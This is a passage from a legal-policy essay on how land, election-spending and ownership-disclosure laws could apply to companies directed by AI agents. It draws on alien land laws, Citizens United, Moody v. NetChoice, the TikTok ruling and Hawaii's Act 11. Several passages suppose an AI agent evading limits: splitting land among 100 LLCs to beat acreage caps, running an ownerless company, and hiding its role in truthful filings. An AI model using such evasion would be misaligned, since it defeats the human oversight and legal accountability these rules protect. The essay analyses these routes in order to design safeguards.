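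Four Chinese citizens living in Florida and an estate agency sued. In *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2025), better known as *Shen v. Simpson*, two of the three Eleventh Circuit judges held that none of the plaintiffs could challenge the ban on purchases, because none had shown that it would stop them from doing anything they planned to do. This was partly because the ban did not cover most of them. Yifan Shen, for instance, had a temporary visa, but she had lived in Florida since 2019 and intended to stay, so her domicile was Florida and the ban did not apply to her. The plaintiffs later dropped the suit.

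The same judges refused to block the registration rule. They accepted that the state might rationally fear Chinese landholding, and cited evidence that Chinese investors and the Chinese government owned nearly 580,000 acres of American farmland at the end of 2021. That is more than twice the current figure. Sales may explain part of the gap, and poor counting of the kind GAO found may explain part of it too.

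Arkansas used a 2023 law, Act 636, to force Syngenta, a seed company owned by the Chinese state, to sell 160 acres. It next targeted Jones Eagle, a cryptocurrency mining company near DeWitt owned by Qimin Chen, a naturalised American citizen born in China. State officials announced an investigation of the company in December 2023, and it sued the following year. In *Eagle v. Ward* (2024), Judge Kristine Baker barred the state from enforcing Act 636 or a companion law on crypto mining against Jones Eagle while the case continues.

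Baker's main reason was that federal law probably overrides the Arkansas statutes, because a federal committee already reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. The Eighth Circuit heard the state's appeal in January 2026. But Law360's *5th Circ. Says Texas Can Block China-Linked Energy Deal* reported that the Fifth Circuit has since found that federal rules do not override a Texas law blocking Chinese investment in the electricity grid. A state law on AI-directed landowners would face less risk of being overridden for now, because no federal body reviews investments by AI-directed companies.

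Texas passed its own land law, SB 17, in 2025. Under it, people and companies from designated countries may not acquire an interest in Texas property, including a lease. Companies controlled by citizens or permanent residents are exempt. Violators can lose the property and be fined $250,000 or half its market value, and a knowing violation is a felony. Three Chinese visa holders challenged the law, but their case failed for the same reason as Shen's. They lived in Texas, and the law applies to people domiciled in China.

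### The alien land laws

Judge Charles Wilson, who dissented in the Florida case, called SB 264 "part of a modern resurgence of 'alien land laws'" (WUSF, 2025). The earlier laws lasted long enough to show what happens when a state tries to bar a class of owners from holding land.

California passed the best known of these laws in 1913. It barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland and limited their leases to three years. Congress then allowed only white immigrants and those of African descent to become citizens, so the phrase meant Asians, although the law did not mention Japan. The state's attorney general, Ulysses Webb, who helped draft the law, said openly that the basis for such legislation was "race undesirability". Washington and about a dozen other states adopted similar laws.

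Japanese farmers and their neighbours soon found ways around the California law, and the state spent the next decade closing them:

- A child born in the United States was a citizen, so parents bought land in the child's name and managed it as guardians. In 1920 California's voters prohibited such guardianships, but the state's supreme court struck that part down two years later.
- Farmers put land into companies in which white friends or lawyers held most of the shares. The 1920 law barred ineligible immigrants from acquiring any shares at all in a company that owned farmland.
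- A citizen sometimes held land in trust for the farmer who had paid for it. The new law presumed that anyone who arranged this meant to evade the ban.
- Others worked the land under contracts that paid them part of the crop, and argued that these were not leases. California banned those too.

The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1923. In *Terrace v. Thompson*, a couple in Washington State wanted to lease their land to a Japanese farmer. The Court asked only whether the state's law was "arbitrary and capricious", and decided it was not, because Washington had based its distinction on Congress's rules on citizenship. Three more decisions that year upheld California's law, including its bans on share purchases and crop contracts.

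The first law plainly failed to achieve its aim. According to census figures, Japanese farmers in California worked about 99,000 acres in 1910 and more than 360,000 in 1920, seven years after the law passed. By 1930 the figure had fallen to about 190,000. Scholars disagree about how much of that decline the stricter 1920 law caused, because farm prices collapsed in the same years and Congress ended Japanese immigration in 1924. The number of Japanese farms recovered in the 1930s, when many of the citizen children had grown up and could own land without workarounds.

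California brought most of its suits to seize land after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Kajiro Oyama had paid for eight acres near San Diego in the 1930s and put them in the name of his young son Fred, a citizen. In 1944, while the federal government was keeping the family away from the West Coast, the state sued to take the land. The Supreme Court ruled for Fred in 1948 because California had presumed the gift was fraudulent based on his father's nationality, while other American children could accept land from their parents without that presumption. The Court did not decide whether the ban itself was lawful.

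Four years later, California's supreme court struck down the law. Sei Fujii, a newspaper publisher, had bought a lot in Los Angeles to test the law, and the court held that it violated his right to equal protection. Congress removed the last racial bars to citizenship the same year, and California's voters repealed the law in 1956.

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Terrace*, however. The Eleventh Circuit relied on it in 2025, explaining that lower courts must follow even a discredited precedent until the justices overrule it. It also reasoned that courts need not apply strict scrutiny to a law that exempts permanent residents.

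### Which lessons apply to AI

The worst harm from the alien land laws fell on families who, because of their race, lost farms they had built. They could not escape the laws by becoming citizens, because Congress would not let them. A company has no race and no home to lose, so these harms do not apply to it. The lenient test in *Terrace* is hard to defend when a state classifies people by ancestry, but states routinely classify companies by type. Several farm states, for example, already keep most corporations, American or foreign, from owning farmland.

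Those corporate farming laws may be a better precedent for AI than any law about foreigners, because they restrict corporations as a kind of owner, even when citizens own the company. Federal judges struck down South Dakota's law in 2003 and Nebraska's in 2006, but for discriminating against out-of-state owners rather than for restricting corporations. A state that wanted to limit land ownership by AI-directed entities would have to treat in-state and out-of-state entities the same.

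The history of evasion does apply to AI, and evasion is easier for an AI agent. A Japanese farmer who wanted to put land in another name needed somebody he could trust. A friend might keep the farm, a lawyer charged a fee, and a child took 21 years to come of age. These problems limited the number of nominees. An AI agent needs only a new LLC, which costs a few hundred dollars and carries no risk that a nominee will keep the land.

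Enforcement also tends to spread from the excluded owner to people who share that owner's family or origin. California first restricted immigrants and later presumed that a citizen child was party to a fraud. Arkansas passed a law about foreign governments and soon investigated an American from China. Officials enforcing an AI rule would be tempted to do the same, because they cannot see whether software runs a company and will look for outward signs. A computing business with an immigrant owner, or one that uses a Chinese model, would probably attract attention long before a family trust in Iowa run entirely by an AI system. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring evidence about who makes the company's decisions before an investigation starts.

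### What a filing duty would catch

None of these land laws mentions AI. Suppose Congress amended AFIDA to require AI-directed entities to report their land, just as foreigners must.

If a law on AI-directed entities simply copied the percentages, the AIC with a citizen owner (case 3) could buy 500 acres of orchard without filing, just as it would pass an ownership limit on broadcasters. USDA's proposed test works much better because, if "AI system" replaced "foreign person" in the definition, the AI agent's power to sell or lease the orchard would be enough to require a report. The company would have to file the report, which should also name the citizen.

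The new definition would also cover a simple way to avoid an ownership rule. The citizen could buy the orchard personally, so that an American owned it on paper, and sign a contract letting the same software manage it, much as Japanese farmers worked under crop contracts when they could not lease. USDA's wording covers contracts, so the definition would still apply to the AI system. But it might cover far too much, because USDA's list of powers includes "use of the property" and many ordinary farms will soon let software decide when to plant and what to sell. A sensible version for AI would cover only selling, leasing and mortgaging the land, which owners do rarely and can easily do themselves.

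AFIDA already applies to the AIC with a hidden foreign owner (case 4), because a foreigner holds all of it through the Delaware company. If the owner doesn't report this, USDA will probably not find out. Whether state bans apply would depend on where the owner lives. An owner domiciled in Shanghai could not use the AIC to buy land in Florida or Texas, but one who had settled in Seattle on a work visa probably could. Florida's affidavit is useful in this case because someone has to swear to the purchase even if the state suspects nothing. If the law required the member's owner to swear, a foreigner barred from buying would have to lie to complete the purchase, and that lie would itself be a crime.

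The present law does not cover the company with no human member (case 5), and neither did broadcasting law. USDA's proposal comes close to addressing it. The proposal would trace "circular ownership" and shell corporations to find hidden owners, so its drafters have evidently considered companies that own each other. But they expect to find a foreigner among the owners, and in case 5 there is only software. An AI version would need to require the company to report when the search finds no human with authority over the land.

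One advantage of regulating land rather than campaign money is that land stays in place. A donation is gone by the time anyone investigates, and an ownerless company with an empty bank account has nothing to seize. Under the Senate's draft farm bill, USDA could place a lien on the land for an unpaid penalty, and California took the land outright. Either remedy works against a company that has no human to fine or imprison.

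### Why a cap on each company fails

Some states allow foreigners to own farmland up to a limit. Wisconsin, for example, generally limits foreigners who live abroad to 640 acres, or one square mile. A legislature that thought a total ban on AI-directed landowners was excessive might adopt a similar limit, which would let an AI-directed bakery own a wheat field but prevent it from acquiring very large holdings.

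If each AI-directed entity were limited to 640 acres, an AI agent could still acquire 64,000 acres through 100 companies and run them all as one farm. Even at the $1,000 a year that Delaware proposes to charge each AIC, the companies would cost $100,000 a year, or about $1.56 an acre. If the land is worth $4,000 an acre, that annual cost is about 0.04% of the holding's $256 million value. Ordinary LLCs would cost even less.

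Human owners have avoided acreage limits by dividing ownership among many people. Federal law has long limited how much land one owner can irrigate with subsidised water, and since 1982 the usual limit has been 960 acres. Around 1989 J. G. Boswell, a huge cotton grower in California, transferred about 23,000 acres to a trust for 326 of its employees. Each employee's share was roughly 71 acres, far below the limit, and the land continued to operate as a single farm. An AI agent would not need the 326 real people or the extensive legal work that Boswell needed to do this.

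The obvious fix is to count all land belonging to the same owner toward one limit, which works when there is an owner to find. In case 3, the citizen's 100 AICs would share one 640-acre allowance. The foreigner's AICs in case 4 would too, once somebody had identified the foreigner. (Delaware's rule against one AIC owning another does little to help, because an AIC can own any number of ordinary LLCs.) In case 5, there may be 100 companies with no owners, so their land could not be combined this way.

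Adding up the holdings of companies that act in concert, as AFIDA does for its 10% threshold, seems to suit case 5, but it is hard to tell when programs act in concert. If one AI agent instructs 100 companies, they clearly do. If 100 strangers each own an AIC that runs on the same model, and all of them buy almond orchards in the same month, they may only have received the same advice. Counting them as one owner would bar the hundredth citizen from buying an orchard because of the other 99 purchases.

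Missouri has also capped the share of the state's farmland that all foreigners together may own. Splitting land among many companies doesn't get around this kind of cap, because 100 companies with 640 acres each add as much to the total as one company with 64,000. But a statewide cap on AI-directed companies would have to be first come, first served, which would favor those that bought earliest. It would also require an accurate running total, and USDA's experience with foreign-owned land suggests that a total based on voluntary reports would be too low.

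Farm subsidy law handles layered ownership better. Farmers used to multiply their payments by dividing their farms among companies, each of which could claim up to the limit. Since 2008, the law has counted a company's payments against the limits of the people who own it, tracing ownership through up to four layers. If another company still owns part of the fourth layer, USDA reduces the payment by that share. USDA doesn't have to find the ultimate owner, because owners who want the full payment must arrange for people to hold the shares within those four layers.

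A land rule could work the same way if a county refused to record a deed until the buyer named the people behind the purchase, and counted the acreage toward each person's limit. A company in case 5 would have nobody to name, so it could not register title to any land, however many companies its software formed. Citizens could still lend their names for a fee, as a few Californians did a century ago, but each would use up their own allowance. With a limit of 640 acres per person, the AI agent would have to recruit 100 people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.

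## Constitutional objections when citizens own the entity or want to hear it

Judges rarely interfere with limits on buying farmland, but they closely examine any law that bars someone from spending money on an election. If Congress or a state barred AI-directed entities from political spending, the first lawsuit would probably come from a citizen who owned one. Voters who wanted to hear the entity's message might also sue. The government could answer both by arguing that nothing software produces or decides counts as speech. Or it could try to avoid the question by never giving such entities the power to spend on politics.

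### The owner's right to speak through a company

Citizens United, a conservative non-profit, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to show it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for messages that expressly urged a vote for or against a candidate, or for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court struck down both bans by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, described corporations as "associations of citizens" and reasoned that people keep their right to political speech when they organise as a company. He left open whether the government could stop foreigners from influencing elections, because the bans were not limited to foreign or mostly foreign-funded companies.

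Because a citizen owns the AIC in case 3, that open question does not help a government that wants to silence the AIC. The government's best reply is that the citizen can speak as an individual. Shareholders in a large company gain by pooling their money, because few of them could afford a national advertisement alone. An AIC's only member has no one to pool money with and can withdraw the profits to buy the same advertisement. The citizen would lose little beyond some privacy and perhaps some money to tax.

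Kennedy rejected the government's similar argument that a corporation could set up a political action committee, because the committee would be a separate association and a burden to run. His reasoning also did not depend on how many owners a company has. A baker who trades as a one-person LLC, for example, may buy an advertisement against a flour tariff in the bakery's name. A court would therefore probably treat a complete ban on case 3's spending as a ban on political speech and require a compelling reason for it.

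A rule that required the citizen to choose the recipient would have a better chance of being upheld, because it would silence nobody and take the citizen only a few minutes. The government could argue that the company's right to speak comes from its owner, so the law may require some evidence that the owner is speaking. The citizen could still object that people who give $100 to a political action committee don't have to approve each contribution it makes with their money.

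Case 5 has no owner who could object. The Supreme Court explained in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a religious-exercise case, that the law gives rights to corporations in order to protect the people associated with them, such as shareholders, officers and employees. The ownerless company may have a few employees, but the money it spends on politics does not belong to them.

The absence of owners can't by itself deny a company speech rights, though. Many universities, hospitals and foundations are non-profit corporations that nobody owns, and they plainly have speech rights. They differ from the company in case 5 because human trustees run them. The founder of that company might also claim to be speaking through it, much as people leave money to a foundation that will promote their views after they die. That comparison is fair while the software follows the founder's instructions, but it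 gets weaker as the software starts to make choices the founder never considered.

The Court has also defended corporate speech without relying on owners' rights. When it let corporations spend on ballot measures in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on who is speaking. On that view, the company in case 5 could rely on the rights of its audience.

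### The right to hear a speaker who has no rights

The strongest precedent for citizens who want to hear foreign speech comes from a lawsuit over a Chinese magazine. A 1962 law told the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad if it was "communist political propaganda" and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union, received such a notice about a copy of the *Peking Review*. He wasn't a subscriber, but he was annoyed enough to sue (Petti 2024, *The War on 'Foreign Influence' Has Become a War*).

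In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent, the first time it had overruled Congress on First Amendment grounds. Justice William O. Douglas thought that even having to return a card would deter people, because they would hesitate to ask officials for literature that the government had condemned. Justice William Brennan added that the case might have been harder if it had turned on the foreign publishers' rights, but the addressees were asserting their own right to receive the material. So it may not matter that an AI system, like a publisher in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights.

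In *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy* (2026), law professor John Martin builds on *Lamont*. Martin argues that a law against foreigners paying for issue advocacy to influence American politics would burden the Americans who would otherwise have heard the messages. The government's interest in self-government probably extends to such messages, but foreigners also know things that help voters decide, especially on trade, climate, military aid and immigration. One of Martin's examples is a group of temporary residents who pool their money for a pro-immigration campaign. In Martin's survey, many Americans appeared willing to consider foreign messages when they vote. Martin concludes that legislatures may restrict such advocacy with spending limits and strict disclosure, but shouldn't ban it.

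The case for protecting speech because it gives listeners useful knowledge is weaker for AI than for foreigners. A Mexican exporter knows things about a tariff that a voter in Ohio does not. An AIC's AI agent may have a good argument about the tariff, but the voter can get a similar one from a chatbot whenever she likes, even under a spending ban. The ban would only stop the agent from paying to reach people who had not asked to hear from it.

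In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that a contribution shows that the donor supports a candidate but does not explain why. Voters would therefore lose almost nothing if an AIC could not donate to candidates, but they would lose more if it could not buy its own advertisements, which contain arguments. A legislature that wanted to test a ban on AI-directed spending would be safest starting with direct contributions.

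Listeners have lost before, but in cases about foreign speakers. The ban in *Bluman* kept New Yorkers from reading a Canadian's flyers, and the Supreme Court affirmed without mentioning those readers. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist who had been refused entry to the country. The Court acknowledged their interest but deferred to the government's power over immigration. The government has no such power over a Delaware company, so listeners might do better against a rule on AI-directed entities.

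Citizens who challenge the law as listeners would have to show that it harms them in particular. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court required listeners to have a specific connection to the speaker they want to hear. A subscriber to an AI-directed entity's political newsletter would have that connection, but a voter with only a general interest in political debate would not.

A legislature might reply that listeners need protection from AI because software can produce enough messages to overwhelm them. *Buckley* is a serious obstacle to that argument, since the Court refused to let the government restrict some speakers to make others relatively louder. Petti doubts that covert campaigns achieve much, and describes Israeli operatives who spammed three members of Congress with replies often written by ChatGPT and sometimes mixed up their fake accounts. Those operatives used models from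 a few years ago, and an AI-directed campaign today would be far more competent. Even if the danger is real, a label would address part of it while leaving people free to listen.

### Whether what an AI produces is speech

Both objections assume that there is speech to protect. Peter Salib, a law professor who co-wrote the proposal to give AIs contract and property rights, denies this in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that software has no right to speak, so its outputs could be protected only if a human were speaking through it. The developers aren't speaking through it, because they build a model that can produce almost any sentence and don't know which ones it will produce. Neither is the user who asks a question, because she doesn't know the answer yet. Salib thinks listeners' rights don't protect the outputs either, because a right to receive speech applies only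 where there is speech to receive.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson disagree in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that the program has no rights of its own, but argue that the speech rights of the people involved protect its output. Companies train their models to answer in some ways and not others, users write with the models' help, and readers want the results. Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski had already gone further in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* (2017). They pointed out that courts usually justify free speech by its value to listeners and the danger of letting officials censor it, and that neither reason requires a human speaker.

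Salib's argument works better against developers than against users. In case 1, a campaign manager asks for a draft, reads it and publishes it. The words become the manager's own, as a speechwriter's words become a senator's, and a court would almost certainly protect them. In case 3, nobody reads the words before they go out, so nobody adopts them in this way.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, which runs a chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 following months of conversations with its characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the company invoke its users' rights but refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She wrote that she was "not prepared"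 to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its product to films and video games but had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive in the same way.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway left open for later in the case whether AI output is protected, although people sometimes cite her decision as a ruling that it is not. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

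Later disputes about AI in elections have involved human speakers. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material, in a suit by Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an imitation of her voice. A year later Montana's election regulator decided that three complaints about a committee's AI-generated mailers should be dismissed because the mailers were satire, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute represents the committee, which a former state legislator runs. Both disputes support the manager in case 1, but they give the AIC in case 3 little help because a person had chosen the message in each.

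For political spending, who decided to pay for the words matters more than who wrote them. The AI agent in case 3 could hire a human agency to write its advertisements. Salib would then have to agree that the advertisements were speech, but still no human would have decided to run them.

### Justice Barrett's questions about AI and foreign control

A Supreme Court justice has already asked about decisions of this kind. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform is engaged in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion and added a short one of her own, in which she went through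 three ways a platform might use software:

1. People at the platform decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate, and they write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects this even if the algorithm does most of the deleting unsupervised, because it is carrying out a human choice.
2. The algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. Barrett thought the constitutional answer might be different here.
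3. The owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful content, and the AI works out what counts as hateful. Barrett asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice. Technology, she wrote, may "attenuate" the connection between a platform's actions and a human's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

Barrett next considered foreign ownership. Corporations have First Amendment rights because they are composed of human beings who have them, but foreigners and foreign corporations located abroad have none. If executives abroad decide which viewpoints a platform will carry, a law that overrides their decisions might not trigger First Amendment scrutiny. She also asked whether it would matter that the company employed Americans to build the algorithms at the foreign executives' direction. She left these questions open and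 wrote that courts may have to answer them.

Barrett raised the same doubt about AI control and foreign control, which is whether a human being with First Amendment rights made the decision, though she did not argue that the two are alike. This shared doubt is the best support in any Supreme Court opinion for treating them together. It favors a control test over an ownership threshold, because having an American owner does not settle the matter if somebody or something else makes the decisions.

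On this approach, the company in case 1 is protected, and so probably is the one in case 2, since its directors do vote. The answer in case 3 depends on what the citizen told the AI agent. An instruction to support every House candidate who has pledged to cut corporate taxes leaves the agent little to decide and resembles Barrett's first example, while an instruction to support "good candidates" resembles her third. Case 4 raises both of her doubts, because the software made the choice and the owner, if he lives abroad, has no First Amendment rights.

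Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised the same point in a separate opinion, asking whether decisions that even a system's programmers do not understand are as expressive as human ones. So four of the nine justices signed opinions that questioned whether AI decisions deserve full protection. These opinions do not bind lower courts, though in *Garcia* Conway discussed Barrett's opinion.

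### What the TikTok ruling would support

Six months later the Court had to rule on a real law about foreign control. In 2024 Congress had ordered app stores and hosting companies to stop serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The law named TikTok, and also let the president add other large social media apps that a "foreign adversary" controlled and that threatened national security. The adversaries were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is under an adversary's control if:

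- it has its headquarters, main place of business or charter in one of those countries, or is a person domiciled there;
- such people or companies own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly; or
- it is subject to the direction or control of anyone in the first two groups.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Court upheld the law as applied to TikTok, with no dissents. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, then chose intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than the test for laws that target a message. Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The law passed because China could have used TikTok to gather sensitive data on the app's 170 million American users. The law also left TikTok free to show the same videos under a new owner.

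The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The justices did not rely on this argument, and Gorsuch wrote separately that they were right not to, because what one person calls covert manipulation another may call editorial discretion. A law about AI in politics would mainly target influence over what voters see, so this argument matters more to such a law than the one the justices relied on, but the ruling offers no support for it.

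The rest of the Court's reasoning depends heavily on the involvement of a foreign adversary. The Court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. If the law targeted AI systems instead of foreign adversaries, there would be no hostile government to demand the data, and a bakery's AIC would not hold data on half the country. A ban on election spending would also depend on what the money was for, so a court would probably apply a stricter test.

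A law about control in general might face the easier standard of review. If Congress required a human to have the final say over every company above a certain size, whether or not the company spent money on politics, it could argue that the rule concerned how companies are run and affected speech only incidentally. But such a law would intervene in the economy far more than is needed to keep software out of elections.

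The Court did not examine the 20% figure, because ByteDance owned TikTok's American business outright. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in the joint venture that took over that business in January 2026.

### States that withhold the power to spend

Two states are trying to avoid the speech question. A company has only the powers granted by the law that creates it, and for more than a century states have let their companies do nearly everything a person can. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress argues that a state can withdraw some of those powers. He told the Montana Free Press that *Citizens United* protected companies that already had the power to spend on politics, but "nowhere in any case did it ever say that a state has to give" them that power (Mabie, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*).

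Hawaii acted first, when Governor Josh Green signed Act 11, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), on 14 May 2026. From 1 July 2027, corporations, LLCs and most other entities will keep "the same powers as an individual" except the power to engage, directly or indirectly, in election activity or ballot-issue activity. Both terms mean spending money or anything of value to support or oppose a candidate, committee, party or ballot question. News and commentary are exempt. Political committees keep the power to engage in both activities if they exist only for politics and claim no privilege from the state except limited liability.

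A payment that breaks the rule is *ultra vires* (beyond the company's powers) and void. Penalties include forfeiture of the company's charter privileges, according to the LobbyComply Blog's *Hawaii Governor Signs Bill on the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026).

Act 11 also covers "foreign" corporations, a term that in company law includes those chartered in other American states. This part is harder to defend, because Hawaii didn't create those companies or give them their powers. The legislature evidently thought the law would be pointless without this part. If a final judgment limits the out-of-state rule for corporations in any respect, even for a single company, the entire Act becomes void.

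Montana voters passed their state's version, Initiative 194, by 65% to 34% on 3 November 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. A company that breaks it forfeits all its privileges to do business in Montana, according to Ballotpedia. The sponsor, the Transparent Election Initiative, had first proposed a constitutional amendment, but the state's supreme court rejected it because it made more than one substantive change, as reported in KPAX's *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*. The sponsor then proposed Initiative 194 as an ordinary statute, and the same court refused to review its constitutionality before the vote, according to News From The States.

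Opponents have sued in both states:

- **Montana.** Several non-profits and the state Republican Party filed suit on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The party isn't a corporation, but it says it will lose corporate money that it uses for independent expenditures. The case is before Judge William Mercer, according to Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, won't defend the measure, as Ambarian (2026), in *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*, reported, and O’Brien (2026), in *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*, reported that its sponsor has asked to do so instead.
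- **Hawaii.** The Grassroot Institute, a think tank, sued in June 2026 and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in September. Judge Leslie Kobayashi has both cases. She heard argument in the first on 13 October and will decide the Chamber's request to suspend the law on the written briefs. She had not ruled on either request by 13 November, according to Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, published by a group that supports the law. Hawaii is also about to change its attorney general, and Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask the nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the Act.

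The challengers mainly argue that a ban on speech is still a ban on speech, whatever a state calls it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) describes Act 11 as a sweeping ban of a kind the Supreme Court has repeatedly condemned. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) similarly argues that the state has relabelled speech as a "power" in order to revoke it.

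Supporters can cite an 1819 opinion in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation has only the properties its charter gives it. Justice William Rehnquist relied on that idea in his *Bellotti* dissent to argue that a state need not let its companies take part in politics. But *Citizens United* rejected the argument that companies must give up political speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. In 2012 the Supreme Court issued a one-page opinion striking down Montana's previous ban on corporate election spending, which was a century old.

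CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*, a summary of the watchdog group's brief to the court, argues that the safeguards Kennedy counted on to check corporate spending have failed. They may have, but a trial judge can't overrule the Supreme Court on that ground. Both laws will probably lose in the lower courts, and their supporters mainly hope that the justices will see a new question in them. More than a dozen states have considered similar legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii’s New Law on Corporate Donations Is a Model for US States*.

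### Writing a limit into the AIC

Delaware could easily draft a provision that applies the same idea to AICs alone. The following wording is not from any bill, but adapts Hawaii's section on LLCs to extend the Delaware draft's exception for banking.

> An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, election activity and ballot-issue activity. It has no power to engage in election activity or ballot-issue activity, directly or through an entity it owns or funds, unless its member, or a human being who owns the member, has chosen the recipient and approved the payment.

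Under the draft bill, a member who let the AIC exceed its stated purpose could lose the liability shield, and the AI agent's signed records would make it hard for that member to claim not to have known about a $200,000 donation.

Such a limit would be easier to defend than the laws in Hawaii and Montana. No AICs exist yet, so no existing company would lose anything. A citizen who wanted a company that could spend freely on politics could form an ordinary LLC instead. A similar alternative helped the government in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), where the Supreme Court let Congress deny charities the use of tax-deductible donations for lobbying. Three justices stressed that a charity could still lobby through a sister organisation. Hawaii's legislature cited the similar rule against electioneering by charities, but Act 11 leaves companies with no comparable alternative.

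The limit could still fail if the courts strike down Act 11 on the broad ground that a state can't make silence a condition of incorporation, because the same reasoning would apply to an AIC. The exception for a human's choice would help, because the state could argue that it had not silenced the citizen. Federal law also overrides state rules on spending in federal elections, so a court might confine the limit to state and local elections, even though it is written as company law.

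The bigger weakness is that the limit would fall on the wrong companies. If forming an AIC meant giving up political spending, a founder who cared about politics would put the same software in charge of an ordinary LLC, which has neither the revealing name nor the signed records. Founders could also form their companies in another state, as LoPucki would predict.

Delaware could reduce the incentive by also amending its LLC statute so that an LLC loses the power to spend on politics once it has no human owner, direct or indirect. This would cover case 5 without restricting any living owner, leaving almost no one but listeners with a constitutional objection. It would not cover an ordinary LLC that a citizen owns and software runs, where the owner's objection is as strong as in case 3.

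## Finding out who directs an entity, and making a human answer for it

An LLC run by software looks like any other LLC on paper. Officials have to find out who directs a company before they can apply a law modeled on the ban on foreign money, FARA or the land laws, and foreign owners have been making that difficult for decades.

### How owners hide, and what officials can see

The cheapest way to disguise political money is through a straw donor, who gives someone else's money in their own name. A *nominee* similarly hides a company's owner. The nominee, perhaps a lawyer or a cousin, appears in the records as shareholder or director but follows the real owner's instructions, often under a private contract that nobody files. Layers of companies add delay. If a Delaware LLC belongs to a Nevada LLC, which belongs to a trust in the Cook Islands, an investigator needs a separate set of records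 at each step and may need a foreign court's help to get the trust's. An owner who wants the donor company to look established can buy a shelf company, one formed years ago and never used.

An AI-directed entity can use all of these methods, but it may not need them. A foreign owner hides because accurate records would show a foreign name. Software doesn't appear in the records, so an American who lets software run an LLC can fill in every form truthfully without revealing the software's role.

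Officials learn little from the forms anyway. Delaware does not require a new LLC to name its owners or managers. The company must give a human contact to its registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers for it, but that person can be an employee. The Internal Revenue Service requires the name of a human "responsible party" before it issues a tax number, but tax secrecy rules generally prevent election regulators from seeing that name.

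Congress tried to fix this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. The act required most small companies to report their *beneficial owners*, the human beings who ultimately own or control them, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the company or had "substantial control" over it, which included directing its important decisions even without a formal title. The database was open to law enforcement but not to the public.

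In case 4, the AIC and the Delaware company above it would both have had to report the hidden foreign owner. The Act would have revealed less about AI direction, because a beneficial owner has to be an individual. FinCEN assumed that every company would have at least one person in substantial control. The company with no human member (case 5) might have had nobody to report, though a blank form would have given investigators a reason to look at the company.

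American companies no longer file these reports. The Treasury stopped enforcing the rule against them on 2 March 2025, and an interim rule exempted them later that month. On 11 August 2026, the Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this relieved millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden without compromising national security. Companies formed abroad and registered in a state must still report their foreign owners. A foreigner can avoid that duty by forming a company in Delaware, as the owner in case 4 has done.

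Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They say in their complaint that the rules exempt more than 99.9% of the entities that originally had to report, and that FinCEN plans to delete the old data by February 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). The law firm Sidley noted in *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

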